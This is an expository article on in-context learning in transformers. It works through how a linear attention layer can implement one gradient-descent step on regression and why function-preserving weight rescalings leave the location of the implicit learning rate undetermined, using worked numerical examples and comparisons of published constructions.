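# Where the implicit learning rate sits in an attention layer, and why rescaling the weights makes its location arbitrary

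## What does it mean for an attention layer to have a learning rate?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to improve its predictions from examples in its input, while its weights stay unchanged. *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (2025) recounts that Brown and colleagues coined the term in 2020 with the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. For example, if someone types three countries with their capitals and then a fourth country, the model will usually respond with the fourth capital. GPT-3 is a transformer, a network that passes a sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. Its attention layers are the ones that carry information from one position in the sequence to another.

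One explanation of in-context learning is that attention layers do, in effect, what a training algorithm does. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, measures the error on some examples, finds the direction in which a small change of the weights would reduce it fastest, and moves the weights that way. The learning rate sets how far they move. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2023) constructs a simplified attention layer whose output equals the prediction of a model that has taken one such step on the examples in the prompt. Some factor in the layer must therefore act as the learning rate, and that factor is called the layer's implicit learning rate, or step size, η.

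η describes what the trained transformer does with a prompt in a single pass, and it comes from weights that no longer change. It is different from the learning rate that engineers choose when they train the transformer, which controls how the weights change during training and has no role afterwards.

### One gradient step on a regression problem

Linear regression is the setting in which all of this is exact. There are N examples, each pairing an input vector x_i with a target y_i, and the aim is to find a matrix W such that W x_i comes close to y_i. The squared loss measures how far off W is:

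L(W) = (1/2N) Σ_i ‖W x_i − y_i‖²

Dividing by N turns the sum into an average, and the extra 1/2 only cancels a factor of 2 in the derivative. Starting from some matrix W_0, one step of gradient descent changes it by

ΔW = −η ∇L(W_0) = −(η/N) Σ_i (W_0 x_i − y_i) x_iᵀ

Each example contributes its current error, W_0 x_i − y_i, times its own input (the ᵀ turns the column x_i into a row, so that the product is a matrix of the same shape as W). The prediction for a new input x is then (W_0 + ΔW) x. Multiplying out the part that the step has added gives

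ΔW x = −(η/N) Σ_i (W_0 x_i − y_i)(x_i · x)

where x_i · x is the dot product, a single number that is large when the two inputs are long and point the same way. The change in the prediction is therefore a weighted sum of errors, and each weight is the similarity between an old input and the new one. Attention layers also compute weighted sums whose weights depend on dot products, and the construction rests on that resemblance.

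There is one obstacle. A transformer cannot change its weights while it processes a prompt; all it can change is the vectors passing through it. Von Oswald and colleagues get round this with a rearrangement:

(W_0 + ΔW) x_i − y_i = W_0 x_i − (y_i − ΔW x_i)

The error after the weights change by ΔW equals the error of the old weights, W_0, against shifted targets, y_i − ΔW x_i. A network can therefore take the gradient step by shifting the targets and leaving W_0 unchanged. A sceptical forum post, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, calls this "a delicious mathematical trick" but points out that the proof works only for linear models.

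### What an attention layer computes

The input to an attention layer is a list of vectors called tokens, e_1 to e_N and possibly more. Three matrices turn each token into three further vectors:

- a query, q_j = W_Q e_j
- a key, k_i = W_K e_i
- a value, v_i = W_V e_i

To update token j, the layer takes the dot product of its query with every key, which gives one score per token. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. The layer averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O (von Oswald and colleagues write P), and adds the result to e_j:

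e_j ← e_j + W_O Σ_i softmax_i(k_i · q_j) v_i

Most transformers run several such computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. Each head has its own four matrices, and the layer sums the heads' outputs. The layer adds this sum to e_j instead of replacing it, so each position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that accumulates the contributions of all the layers so far. At the end of the network, a final map called the readout turns the last vector into a prediction.

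Linear attention is the same thing without the softmax. The raw scores serve as the weights:

e_j ← e_j + W_O Σ_i v_i (k_i · q_j)

Substituting the definitions of query, key and value gives the update in full:

e_j ← e_j + W_O W_V (Σ_i e_i e_iᵀ) W_Kᵀ W_Q e_j

The layer's update is now a product of matrices and tokens, with no exponential or division, so doubling any of the four matrices doubles the update. With softmax, this fails for the query and key matrices, because doubling the scores doesn't simply double the attention weights.

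### A layer that takes the step

Von Oswald and colleagues put input and target together in one token, e_i = (x_i, y_i), with x_i in the upper part and y_i in the lower part. The query token holds the new input x but has no target yet, so its lower part starts at −W_0 x, the negative of the untrained model's prediction. They choose the four matrices as follows, where I is an identity matrix and a semicolon separates the upper row of blocks from the lower one.

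| Matrix | Blocks | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| W_K | [I 0; 0 0] | the key keeps the input only: (x_i, 0) |
| W_Q | [I 0; 0 0] | the query keeps the input only: (x_j, 0) |
| W_V | [0 0; W_0 −I] | the value is the error: (0, W_0 x_i − y_i) |
| W_O | (η/N) I | multiplies the sum by η/N |

With these matrices the update of any token j goes through in five lines:

1. The score of example i is k_i · q_j = x_i · x_j.
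2. Value times score is (0, (W_0 x_i − y_i)(x_i · x_j)).
3. Summing over the N examples and applying W_O gives (0, (η/N) Σ_i (W_0 x_i − y_i)(x_i · x_j)).
4. By the formula for the gradient step, the lower part of this vector is −ΔW x_j, so the layer's output is (0, −ΔW x_j).
5. Adding the output to the token gives (x_j, y_j − ΔW x_j).

For an example token, line 5 is the shifted target from the rearrangement above. For the query token, the lower part changes from −W_0 x to −W_0 x − ΔW x = −(W_0 + ΔW) x. This is the negative of the prediction after one gradient step, so the readout multiplies it by −1.

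W_V produces prediction minus target, so the layer adds −ΔW x_j to each token. This is the right correction for the example tokens, because it subtracts what the model has just learned from their targets. The query token receives the same kind of correction, so it has to store its prediction negated. Flipping the sign of W_V would allow the query token to start at +W_0 x and remove the need for the final −1, but the example targets would then move the wrong way. That does no harm in a single layer but would spoil the data for a following one.

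A smaller condition is that only the N examples supply keys and values. If the query token also supplied them, its value would be W_0 x − (−W_0 x) = 2 W_0 x, a term that does not appear in the gradient. When W_0 = 0, this term vanishes and the query token need not be excluded.

*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* points out that one gradient step on a linear model is itself a linear map of the query, so a linear layer should be expected to be able to express it. This is right for a fixed set of examples, but ΔW differs from prompt to prompt. The layer has to compute it each time from products of errors and inputs, which no fixed matrix applied to the query could do. The learning seems to lie in computing ΔW from these products, which η multiplies.

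### The same step with numbers

Suppose the inputs and targets are single numbers. The context holds two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), which both fit y = 2x. Let W_0 = 0 and η = 0.1, and let the query be x = 3.

We first compute the prediction with gradient descent. With W_0 = 0, the errors are −2 and −4. The gradient is the average of each error times its input, (−2 · 1 − 4 · 2)/2 = −5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step is ΔW = −0.1 · (−5) = 0.5, and the prediction for the input 3 is 0.5 · 3 = 1.5.

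Now the attention layer. The query token is (3, 0), and the output matrix multiplies by η/N = 0.1/2 = 0.05.

| Example | Key | Value | Score against the query | Value × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | −2 | 3 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | −4 | 6 | −24 |

The last column sums to −30, and multiplying by 0.05 gives −1.5. The lower part of the query token goes from 0 to −1.5, which the readout turns into 1.5. The two example targets drop from 2 and 4 to 1.5 and 3. With these new targets, the old weight W_0 = 0 has a loss of (1.5² + 3²)/4 = 2.8125, down from 5. W = 0.5 has the same loss with the original targets.

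The right answer was 6, so the layer has covered a quarter of the distance. η controls the size of the step. With η = 0.4, the step would land on W = 2 and the prediction would be 6. With η = 0.8, it would overshoot to W = 4, where the loss is back at 5, and any larger η would leave the loss higher than it was before the step.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the factor η/N would require the output matrix to change with the number of examples, that nothing explains how a transformer would arrive at the right value, and that the factor becomes infinite when there are no examples. I think the infinity is harmless in a layer with frozen weights, because the factor is then a fixed, finite number and a sum over no examples is zero. The dependence on N is real, though. If we keep the output matrix at 0.05 and list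 each of the two examples twice, the sum doubles to −60 and the prediction becomes 3, which is what a gradient step on four examples gives with η = 0.2. A frozen layer fixes η/N, so its step size on the averaged loss grows with the number of examples in the prompt.

### Whether language models do this

For linear attention on linear regression, the layer and the gradient step are provably identical. Researchers disagree about whether large language models learn from their prompts in this way.

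Much of the argument depends on a distinction Shen and colleagues draw between the claim that some weights make a transformer perform gradient descent and the claim that ordinary training on text produces such weights. The construction proves a version of the first claim. Von Oswald and colleagues went further by showing that small trained layers arrived at matching weights, after a correction for scale, but they trained those layers only on regression problems. Existence proofs are also easy to construct in this area. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) builds a transformer with linear attention that gives the closed-form least-squares answer to a simple regression task, which needs no learning rate. Judging by its title, *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) disputes that transformers implement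 a textbook algorithm even when they are trained on synthetic regression.

Tests on language models have mostly gone against a strict equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent. A gradient step on a batch of examples ignores their order, but Shen and colleagues found that LLaMa-7B's predictions change when the same eight examples are reordered. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) gave three language models and two simple classifiers the same examples on six text-classification datasets. On average, the language models agreed slightly more with the nearest-neighbour classifier than with logistic regression, which learns by gradient descent. Narnoli and Surdeanu acknowledge that a more complex gradient-trained classifier might have given a different result.

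The evidence from inside the models is more mixed. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) studies steering vectors, which are averages of a model's internal activations on prompts with examples, added back in on a prompt without any. These vectors carried the kind of error signal a gradient-like update would need, but the models did not use it when generating text. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) is more favorable to the gradient interpretation. It derives a correspondence between attention and a reinforcement-learning update for prompts that include scored attempts, and states that the correspondence holds exactly only under simplifying conditions. A linear attention layer with the weights above does have an η, but whether a commercial language model has one is an open question.

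### When behaviour settles a question about the weights

The construction puts η in W_O, divided by N, but von Oswald and colleagues note that the construction is not unique. The scalar example shows that η's location is arbitrary. If we double W_Q and halve W_O, the scores become 6 and 12, the sum becomes −60, and the output matrix multiplies by 0.025, so the layer still writes −1.5. The two layers give the same output for every other prompt too, but reading the step size off the output matrix gives 0.05 for the original layer and 0.025 for the rescaled one.

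A function-preserving change is a change to the weights that leaves every output of the network the same. It is a function-preserving rescaling when it multiplies weights by factors that compensate for each other, as in the example. A network's orbit is the set of all weight settings reachable from it through function-preserving changes. An invariant is a quantity that has the same value everywhere on an orbit. Neither the entry of W_O nor the entry of W_Q in the example is an invariant.

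Identifiability is the corresponding notion for behaviour. A property of the weights is identifiable if any two networks with the same input-output function must agree on it. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, states that for stacks of attention layers, one can infer a property from the function only if the property is constant across all parameter settings that realize that function, a set Konda calls a fiber. An orbit always lies inside a fiber, but if the orbit includes only some kinds of change, such as rescalings, the fiber may also contain settings outside it.

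One pair of networks that compute the same function but have different values of a property is enough to show that the property is not identifiable, and the pair above does this for the entry of W_O. Showing that a property is identifiable is harder, because it requires ruling out every such pair, including pairs that no known rescaling connects.

"Behaviour" here means the outputs on all possible inputs, with unlimited precision. Konda stresses that a property can pass this test and still affect the outputs so weakly that a finite set of measurements barely detects it. If a property fails the test, more inputs and better instruments cannot help. This matters to Konda because safety arguments about a model's internal computation sometimes rely on behavioural tests, which can support a claim only if they separate the weight settings for which it is true from those for which it is false. "The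 learning rate is in the output matrix" is a claim about internal computation that behaviour alone cannot support.

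## Which rescalings leave the layer's update unchanged?

Doubling W_Q and halving W_O changed no output because the four matrices of a linear attention layer enter its update only in pairs. Grouping them gives

e_j ← e_j + U (Σ_i e_i e_iᵀ) M e_j, where U = W_O W_V and M = W_Kᵀ W_Q

The query–key product M determines the scores, since k_i · q_j = e_iᵀ M e_j, and the output–value product U determines what each token contributes given its score. The sum between U and M contains only tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore require only that these two products match their construction, so the four separate matrices may look quite different from theirs.

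### Inside the query–key product

Take any invertible matrix G with as many rows as a query has entries. Replace W_Q by G W_Q, and replace W_K by G^{-T} W_K, where G^{-T} is the transpose of the inverse of G. The product of the new matrices is

(G^{-T} W_K)ᵀ (G W_Q) = W_Kᵀ G^{-1} G W_Q = W_Kᵀ W_Q = M

so every score stays the same. In the simplest case G is a number c times the identity. Queries then become c times as long and keys 1/c times as long. A negative c also flips the signs of both.

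Other choices of G mix the entries. With two entries per query and key, G = [1 1; 0 1] turns the query (q₁, q₂) into (q₁ + q₂, q₂), and G^{-T} turns the key (k₁, k₂) into (k₁, k₂ − k₁). The new dot product is k₁(q₁ + q₂) + (k₂ − k₁)q₂, which simplifies to the original, k₁q₁ + k₂q₂.

The same freedom exists wherever a network uses two matrices only through their product. For a linear network with two 2×2 matrices, *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) lists four independent ways to move the weights continuously without changing the product: stretching the first coordinate, stretching the second, mixing the two, and rotating them. In general, there are as many independent ways as G has entries. A head with 64 entries per query has 64² = 4,096 of them if W_Q and W_K have full rank, and uniform rescaling is only one.

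This also holds for softmax attention, because softmax receives the same scores and so returns the same attention weights. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) describe this freedom for standard softmax attention in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey of function-preserving changes. A large query matrix therefore doesn't imply a large step size in linear or softmax attention, since the key matrix may be proportionally small.

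### Inside the output–value product

The values allow the same manoeuvre. For any invertible H of the right size, replace W_V by H W_V and W_O by W_O H^{-1}. Then

(W_O H^{-1})(H W_V) = W_O W_V = U

In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, choosing H = (η/N) I turns the output matrix into the identity and the value matrix into (η/N) [0 0; W_0 −I]. The rescaled layer multiplies each error by η/N before taking the score-weighted sum, whereas the original layer multiplies the sum afterward, so the update is the same.

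This freedom also remains with softmax, because each attention weight is a single number that multiplies a whole value vector, so applying H before or after the weighting gives the same result. In a layer with several heads, Zhao and colleagues note that each head has its own G and H, since the output matrix splits into one block per head. Reordering the heads together with their blocks also changes nothing.

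### Between the two products

Linear attention has one further freedom, which moves scale from one product to the other. Replace U by sU and M by M/s, for any nonzero number s. The update becomes

(sU) (Σ_i e_i e_iᵀ) (M/s) e_j = U (Σ_i e_i e_iᵀ) M e_j

Von Oswald and colleagues say their construction is not unique, in part because multiplying P W_V by s and dividing W_K W_Q by s gives an equivalent layer when no nonlinearity stands between them. This does not hold with softmax. (They omit the transpose on W_K there but include it in their appendix.)

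Only a number can be moved between U and M in this way. If we multiply U on the right by a matrix A and M on the left by A's inverse, the sum of e_i e_iᵀ, which differs from prompt to prompt, sits between A and its inverse. A cancels for every U and M only if it commutes with every such sum, and only multiples of the identity do.

The scalar example from the previous section shows the three freedoms together. Recall that the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3, and W_0 = 0. Write each matrix as a number times its original pattern of zeros and ones, and call the numbers o, v, k and q for output, value, key and query. In the original layer they are (0.05, 1, 1, 1). Here is the same computation with (1, 1, 0.1, 0.5):

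| Quantity | Factors (0.05, 1, 1, 1) | Factors (1, 1, 0.1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 1 and 2 | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Query | 3 | 1.5 |
| Scores | 3 and 6 | 0.15 and 0.3 |
| Values | −2 and −4 | −2 and −4 |
| Sum of value × score | −30 | −1.5 |
| After the output matrix | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Prediction | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Two rescalings turn the left column into the right. The first exchanges scale between the products with s = 20, which raises the factor of U from 0.05 to 1 and lowers the factor of M from 1 to 0.05. The second splits this 0.05 into 0.1 for the keys and 0.5 for the query. The prediction is always 30 · o · v · k · q, so any four factors whose product is 0.05 leave it unchanged, and three of them can be chosen freely. The left column contains a weight of 0.05 that can be called η/N, but no weight in the right column has that value.

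Von Oswald and colleagues ran into this ambiguity when they compared trained layers with their construction. To correct for it, they divided the trained M by β, the average of its diagonal entries, and multiplied U by β. The corrected M then looks like the identity on the inputs, and all the remaining scale is in U, whose last diagonal entry they describe as functioning as the learning rate. That reading is valid once M has a fixed scale, but the learning rate appears in U only because they normalized M, and normalizing U instead would have left the same number in M.

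### Between heads that do the same thing

Suppose several linear heads have the same two products up to scale, so that head h has U_h = a_h U and M_h = b_h M. Their combined update is

Σ_h a_h b_h · U (Σ_i e_i e_iᵀ) M e_j

and depends on the heads' strengths, a_h b_h, only through their sum. Two heads with strengths 0.3 and 0.4 do exactly what two heads with strengths 0.5 and 0.2 do, because both pairs add up to 0.7. So do 0.7 and 0, or 1.7 and −1. In the scalar example, heads with strengths 0.03 and 0.02 would contribute 0.9 and 0.6 to the prediction of 1.5.

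The earlier rescalings act within a head, where the factors multiply, so halving one offsets doubling another whatever their values. The strengths of different heads add, so the factors that keep their total unchanged depend on the starting strengths. For example, going from 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.2 keeps the total at 0.7 by multiplying the first strength by 5/3 and the second by 1/2. The same factors would change the total for most other pairs.

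If two heads share exactly the same M, the layer's output depends only on U₁ + U₂, so one can add any matrix to U₁ and subtract it from U₂ without changing the output, provided the heads are wide enough to represent the results. This also works with softmax, because two heads with identical scores have identical attention weights. Under softmax, however, it fails if the M matrices differ even by a scale factor.

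In linear attention even unlike heads can trade. Write S for the sum of e_i e_iᵀ. Then

(U₁ + U₂) S M₁ + U₂ S (M₂ − M₁) = U₁ S M₁ + U₂ S M₂

In the layer on the left side, the second head's output–value product is added to the first head's, and the second head computes its scores with M₂ − M₁. Again the heads must be wide enough, since M₂ − M₁ may have a higher rank than either matrix. Full-width heads, like those in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, are always wide enough.

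### Into the readout and the embedding

If training can change the readout's factor of −1, that factor belongs to the same product as the other four. Doubling the readout and halving W_O then leaves the prediction at 1.5, but it halves the update that the layer writes into the residual stream.

Doubling the readout while halving W_O leaves the prediction unchanged only when W_0 = 0. The readout multiplies everything in the lower part of the query token, including the value there before the layer acted, which is −W_0 x. If this value is not zero, doubling the readout also doubles the untrained model's prediction. Halving W_O does not correct this, so the token's starting value would have to be halved as well.

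The problem does not arise in the model of Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, which applies a readout vector h directly to the attention output and does not add the original token back in. Its prediction is

ŷ = hᵀ W_V (Σ_i e_i e_iᵀ) W_Kᵀ W_Q e

where e is the query token. The model has no separate output matrix. Mahankali and colleagues combine the readout and the value matrix into one vector, w = W_Vᵀ h, and observe that the weights affect the output only through w and M. Scale can pass between h and W_V without changing w, much as it passes between W_O and W_V in a layer that has both.

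An embedding, the map that turns raw data into tokens, adds its own scale. Suppose it multiplies inputs by a and targets by b. A target enters the computation once, through its value, so b counts once. An input counts twice, because the example's input goes into the key and the query's input goes into the query. Doubling a in the scalar example raises the scores from 3 and 6 to 12 and 24, and the output matrix must then shrink by a factor of four to keep the prediction at 1.5. With W_0 = 0 and a readout factor r, the prediction is proportional to

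r · o · v · k · q · a² · b

If all seven numbers are trainable, any of them can absorb a change in the others.

### Biases, rotary encoding and shared heads

Von Oswald and colleagues omit bias terms, but many attention layers include them, so that a query is W_Q e + b_Q instead of W_Q e. The same rescalings still leave the update unchanged if the query, key and value biases are transformed along with their matrices. When G multiplies W_Q, it must also multiply b_Q, and G^{-T} must multiply the key bias. Likewise, H must multiply the value bias, but the output bias stays the same because it is added after H has cancelled. Zhao and colleagues give the same rule for a two-layer linear network.

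Rescaling the query weights without the bias changes the layer's function. Let the query be 1 · x + 1, which is 4 for x = 3. If we double only the weight, we get 7 instead of 8, and halving the keys no longer restores the old scores. The exchange between the two products must also scale whole vectors, so one can divide the queries, including their bias, by s and multiply W_O by s.

Rotary position encoding restricts the query–key freedom more severely. Many language models use it to make scores depend on the distance between tokens. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. If R_j is the combined rotation at position j, the score is

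(R_i k_i) · (R_j q_j) = k_iᵀ R_{j−i} q_j

because two rotations by position combine into one by distance. Changing the weights with G turns this into k_iᵀ G^{-1} R_{j−i} G q_j, and the two factors of G cancel only if G commutes with the rotation at every distance.

With rotary position embeddings, scaling queries by c and keys by 1/c still preserves every score, because a scalar commutes with any matrix. Rescaling only one query entry and the matching key entry this way can change the scores. For example, at a distance where the rotation turns a pair of entries by 90 degrees, the pair contributes k₂q₁ − k₁q₂ to the score. Doubling q₁ and halving k₁ would change this to 2k₂q₁ − k₁q₂/2.

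If W_Q and W_K have full rank and all pairs turn at different speeds, each less than half a turn per position, the only matrices that satisfy this condition are those that scale and rotate each pair separately. This leaves two free numbers per pair, or 64 for queries with 64 entries, down from 4,096. M alone no longer determines the scores, because the score at distance δ depends on W_Kᵀ R_δ W_Q. Values are not rotated, so the output–value freedom is unchanged, and in linear attention scale can still move between the query–key and output–value sides.

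In grouped-query attention, another common design, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory, but each head keeps its own query and output matrices. If we replace the shared key matrix W_K with G^{-T} W_K, we must multiply every query matrix in the group by the same G to compensate. Similarly, if we replace the shared value matrix W_V with H W_V, we must multiply every output block in the group by the same H^{-1}. A layer with 32 query heads in 8 groups therefore has 8 independent choices of G and 8 of H, instead of 32 of each.

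For scalar rescalings, this means that doubling one head's queries and halving the keys to compensate also changes the neighbouring heads. In linear attention, one can instead double the head's query matrix and halve its output block, since each head still has its own version of both.

### Where published constructions write the step size

Papers on in-context gradient descent use these freedoms, usually without comment, when they choose how to write their weights. Von Oswald and colleagues put η/N in the output matrix. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, put the step size in the query–key product. Their layer has only two matrices, P for the output–value side and Q for the query–key side, with the blocks

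P = [0 0; 0 1] and Q = −[A 0; 0 0]

The layer multiplies its result by a separate factor 1/n, where n is the number of examples, and the readout multiplies by −1. Starting from the model w = 0, one layer then computes the prediction of the updated model w − A ∇R(w), where R is the averaged squared loss. If A = γI, this is an ordinary gradient step with learning rate γ. Otherwise, A is a preconditioner, a matrix that gives different directions different step sizes.

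Compared with von Oswald and colleagues' version, the step size and a minus sign have moved from U to M. A single exchange with s = −1/η makes both changes. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge this freedom in the one-layer case, where they say that their solution for the weights that minimize the training loss holds "up to re-scaling", meaning that one may multiply P by a number and divide Q by the same number.

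Mahankali and colleagues make η the last diagonal entry of the value matrix and use the readout h = (0, 1). Since only the product W_Vᵀ h matters, putting 1 in the value matrix and using h = (0, η) would work equally well. They say a unique η makes the construction optimal, which is true once the other entries are fixed at 0 and 1. Their η also has a different meaning from von Oswald and colleagues' η, because Mahankali and colleagues sum the squared errors in the loss, while von Oswald and colleagues average them. For two examples, a learning rate of 0.1 on the average is equivalent to 0.05 on the sum.

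A fourth construction comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, study the task of estimating how much reward will follow from a given state, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ at every step. A feature vector φ describes each state, and the estimate is w · φ. Temporal-difference learning, or TD, adjusts w after each move from one state to the next:

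w ← w + α (R + γ w · φ′ − w · φ) φ

φ describes the old state, φ′ describes the new one, R is the reward received on the way, and α is the learning rate. The bracketed term is an error, as in regression, but its target R + γ w · φ′ includes the model's own estimate for the next state, which depends on w. TD ignores that dependence when computing the step's direction, so Wang and colleagues call it a semi-gradient method rather than gradient descent.

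Each token in their linear attention layer holds one transition, (φ, γφ′, R), except the query token, which is (φ, 0, 0) for the state being evaluated. P again has a single 1 in its bottom-right corner. Q has the blocks −Cᵀ and Cᵀ side by side in its top rows and zeros elsewhere. With C = αI, a layer performs one TD step averaged over all the transitions in the prompt, so α is in the query–key product, as in Ahn and colleagues' construction. The layer also has a separate factor of 1/n and a readout of −1.

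The scalar example fits here too. At w = 0 the model's estimates vanish and the TD error is just the reward, so the first step is the same as a regression step with rewards as targets. If the features are 1 and 2, the rewards 2 and 4, and the query state has feature 3, all four constructions predict 1.5, with the following factors for η = α = 0.1:

| Construction | Output–value factor | Query–key factor | Fixed factor | Readout | Step size written in |
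|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Oswald and colleagues | −0.05 | 1 | none | −1 | output matrix |
| Ahn and colleagues | 1 | −0.1 | 1/2 | −1 | query–key product |
| Mahankali and colleagues | 0.05 | 1 | none | 1 | value matrix |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | −0.1 | 1/2 | −1 | query–key product |

Each row multiplies out to 0.05, and 0.05 · 30 = 1.5, so for prompts of this length the location of the step size is a choice of notation. When the length changes, it matters whether the factor 1/n is fixed. If n is the actual number of examples, listing each example twice leaves the prediction at 1.5, but with the frozen output matrix the prediction doubled. Rescaling the weights cannot turn one behaviour into the other.

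Wang and colleagues also describe a family of one-layer weights in which the corner of P is η and the active block of Q is c times the identity. Multiplying out the layer shows that the learning rate is α = −ηc, not η, so η and c must have opposite signs for the step to go in the right direction. Their trained transformers sometimes had the negatives of both constructed matrices, which is an exchange with s = −1, and they flipped the signs back before plotting.

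They also divided each matrix by its own largest absolute entry, so that all entries would lie between −1 and 1. This change is not compensated, because P and Q may shrink by unrelated factors and nothing is scaled up to offset this. The plots can therefore confirm that the trained matrices have the pattern TD requires, but they don't show the size of α. Von Oswald and colleagues' correction with β preserves the size of α.

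Wang and colleagues show that a change other than rescaling can also preserve a network's predictions. In a one-layer network, setting the second block of Q (the Cᵀ on the right) to zero changes no prediction on prompts of the prescribed form, because that block multiplies the middle part of the query token, which is always zero. The two versions of Q are not multiples of each other, so none of the rescalings above turns one into the other. When Wang and colleagues trained one-layer networks, they found the version with the zero block. With two or more layers the block matters, because it affects how the first layer updates the example tokens that the next layer reads. Their trained networks with two, three and four layers, which used the same weights in every layer, had this block.

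## Which combination of weights does behaviour fix, and is it a learning rate?

The rescalings change every factor of the step size but not the prediction, so the prediction must depend on some combination of weights that they leave unchanged. In a single linear attention layer, this combination is a matrix. The derivation, which doesn't come from a paper, assumes scalar targets y_i, W_0 = 0, a query token (x, 0) that supplies no key or value, and a readout that multiplies the query token's label entry (the one that holds the target) by r.

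The prediction depends only on the bottom row of U and the columns of M that multiply x. The other rows of U write outside the label entry, where the readout ignores them, and the rest of M multiplies the query's own label entry, which is zero. Ahn and colleagues begin their proofs with this simplification, and *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) adds that training therefore never changes the other rows of the value matrix.

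In the regression constructions above, the bottom row of U has one nonzero entry, u, in the label position. The relevant columns of M have a block M_x that acts on the inputs, with zeros below it. The prediction is then

ŷ = r u Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ M_x x = (1/N) Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ A x, where A = N r u M_x

Von Oswald and colleagues' layer has r = −1, u = −η/N and M_x = I, which gives A = ηI. Exchanging scale between U and M multiplies u by s and divides M_x by s, so A stays the same. In the scalar example, A is 0.1 in every rescaled version.

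### Reading A off the predictions

A is identifiable because d² simple prompts are enough to recover it, where d is the number of input entries. In each prompt, one example has target 1 and an input with a 1 in position a and zeros elsewhere, all the other examples are zero, and the query has a 1 in position b and zeros elsewhere. The prediction is then A_ab/N, so using every pair of positions gives all of A. Two layers that agree on every prompt of length N must therefore have the same A.

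This requires inputs that vary in every direction. If the second input entry is zero in every prompt, the second row and column of A only multiply zeros, so two layers can differ in those entries and still behave identically.

Trained layers may also have nonzero weights where the constructions have zeros. Let the bottom row of U be (pᵀ, u), and let the columns of M have a row mᵀ below M_x. The prediction becomes

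ŷ = r Σ_i (p · x_i + u y_i)(x_iᵀ M_x x + y_i m · x)

Multiplying this out gives some terms without the target, some with the target once and some with its square. Only the terms with the target once look like a gradient step from zero, and their matrix is

A = N r (u M_x + p mᵀ)

We can isolate these terms by flipping the sign of every target in the prompt, subtracting the new prediction from the old one, and halving the result. The other terms cancel, so A is identifiable in this more general layer too.

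The extra term p mᵀ allows a layer to swap the roles of inputs and targets, which no rescaling of the original layer can do. In the scalar example, the swapped layer uses the targets 2 and 4 as keys and the negated inputs −1 and −2 as values. The scores against the query 3 are 6 and 12, and the sum of value times score is −6 − 24 = −30, as before.

Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, study one head of linear attention with at least two tokens and the outputs at all positions visible. They prove that the function determines U and M up to multiplying one by a nonzero number and dividing the other by it, with two exceptions. If the output is always zero, one matrix must be zero, but the other can be anything. If both matrices have rank one, the swap of keys and values is also possible. They also show that M determines W_Q and W_K up to the invertible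 matrix G when M has the highest rank the head's width allows. The list of rescalings in the previous section is therefore nearly complete for one head.

Someone who sees only the prediction learns less than this. With nine input entries, U and M have 100 entries each, but the prediction uses only 10 from U and 90 from M. With several heads, the prediction fixes the sum of the heads' matrices A.

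### One matrix, several learning rates

Gradient descent starts from zero, where the gradient of the averaged loss is −(1/N) Σ_i y_i x_i. The layer predicts with the weight vector Aᵀ (1/N) Σ_i y_i x_i. (A is symmetric in all the examples below, so the transpose makes no difference.) If A = ηI, the learning rate is η. For any other A, one must choose how to split it into a learning rate and a preconditioner.

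The matrix A = diag(0.8, 0.2) moves the first weight by 0.8 times its gradient and the second by 0.2 times its gradient. We want to write A = ηB, where η is the learning rate and B is the preconditioner.

| Convention for B | η | B |
|---|---|---|
| Its eigenvalues average 1 | 0.5 | diag(1.6, 0.4) |
| Its largest eigenvalue is 1 | 0.8 | diag(1, 0.25) |
| Its determinant is 1 | 0.4 | diag(2, 0.5) |

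The last convention makes η the geometric mean of A's eigenvalues. Von Oswald and colleagues' correction, which divides M by its average diagonal entry, is closest to the first convention. All three rows describe the same weights and the same function, so even someone with full access to the network could not tell which η is right.

The conventions also fail for different matrices. For diag(0.8, −0.2), which moves uphill in the second direction, the geometric mean is not a real number. For diag(0.8, 0), it is zero even though the layer takes a step.

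Matrices with zeros like this arise naturally. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) derives the best one-layer linear attention model when the query–key product has limited rank and the prompt supplies a noisy estimate of the true weight vector. The best model keeps the directions in which the tasks vary most and shrinks the estimate along each according to the noise. Minimizing the loss one direction at a time gives a factor of λ/(λ + τ²), where λ is the variance of the tasks in that direction and τ² is the variance of the noise. For task variances of 4 and 0.25 and a noise variance of 1, the factors are 0.8 and 0.2, as in the table. If the rank is limited to one, the second factor is zero. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) analyzes the training dynamics and likewise finds that linear attention learns to scale its inputs along fixed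 principal directions.

### Changing the units

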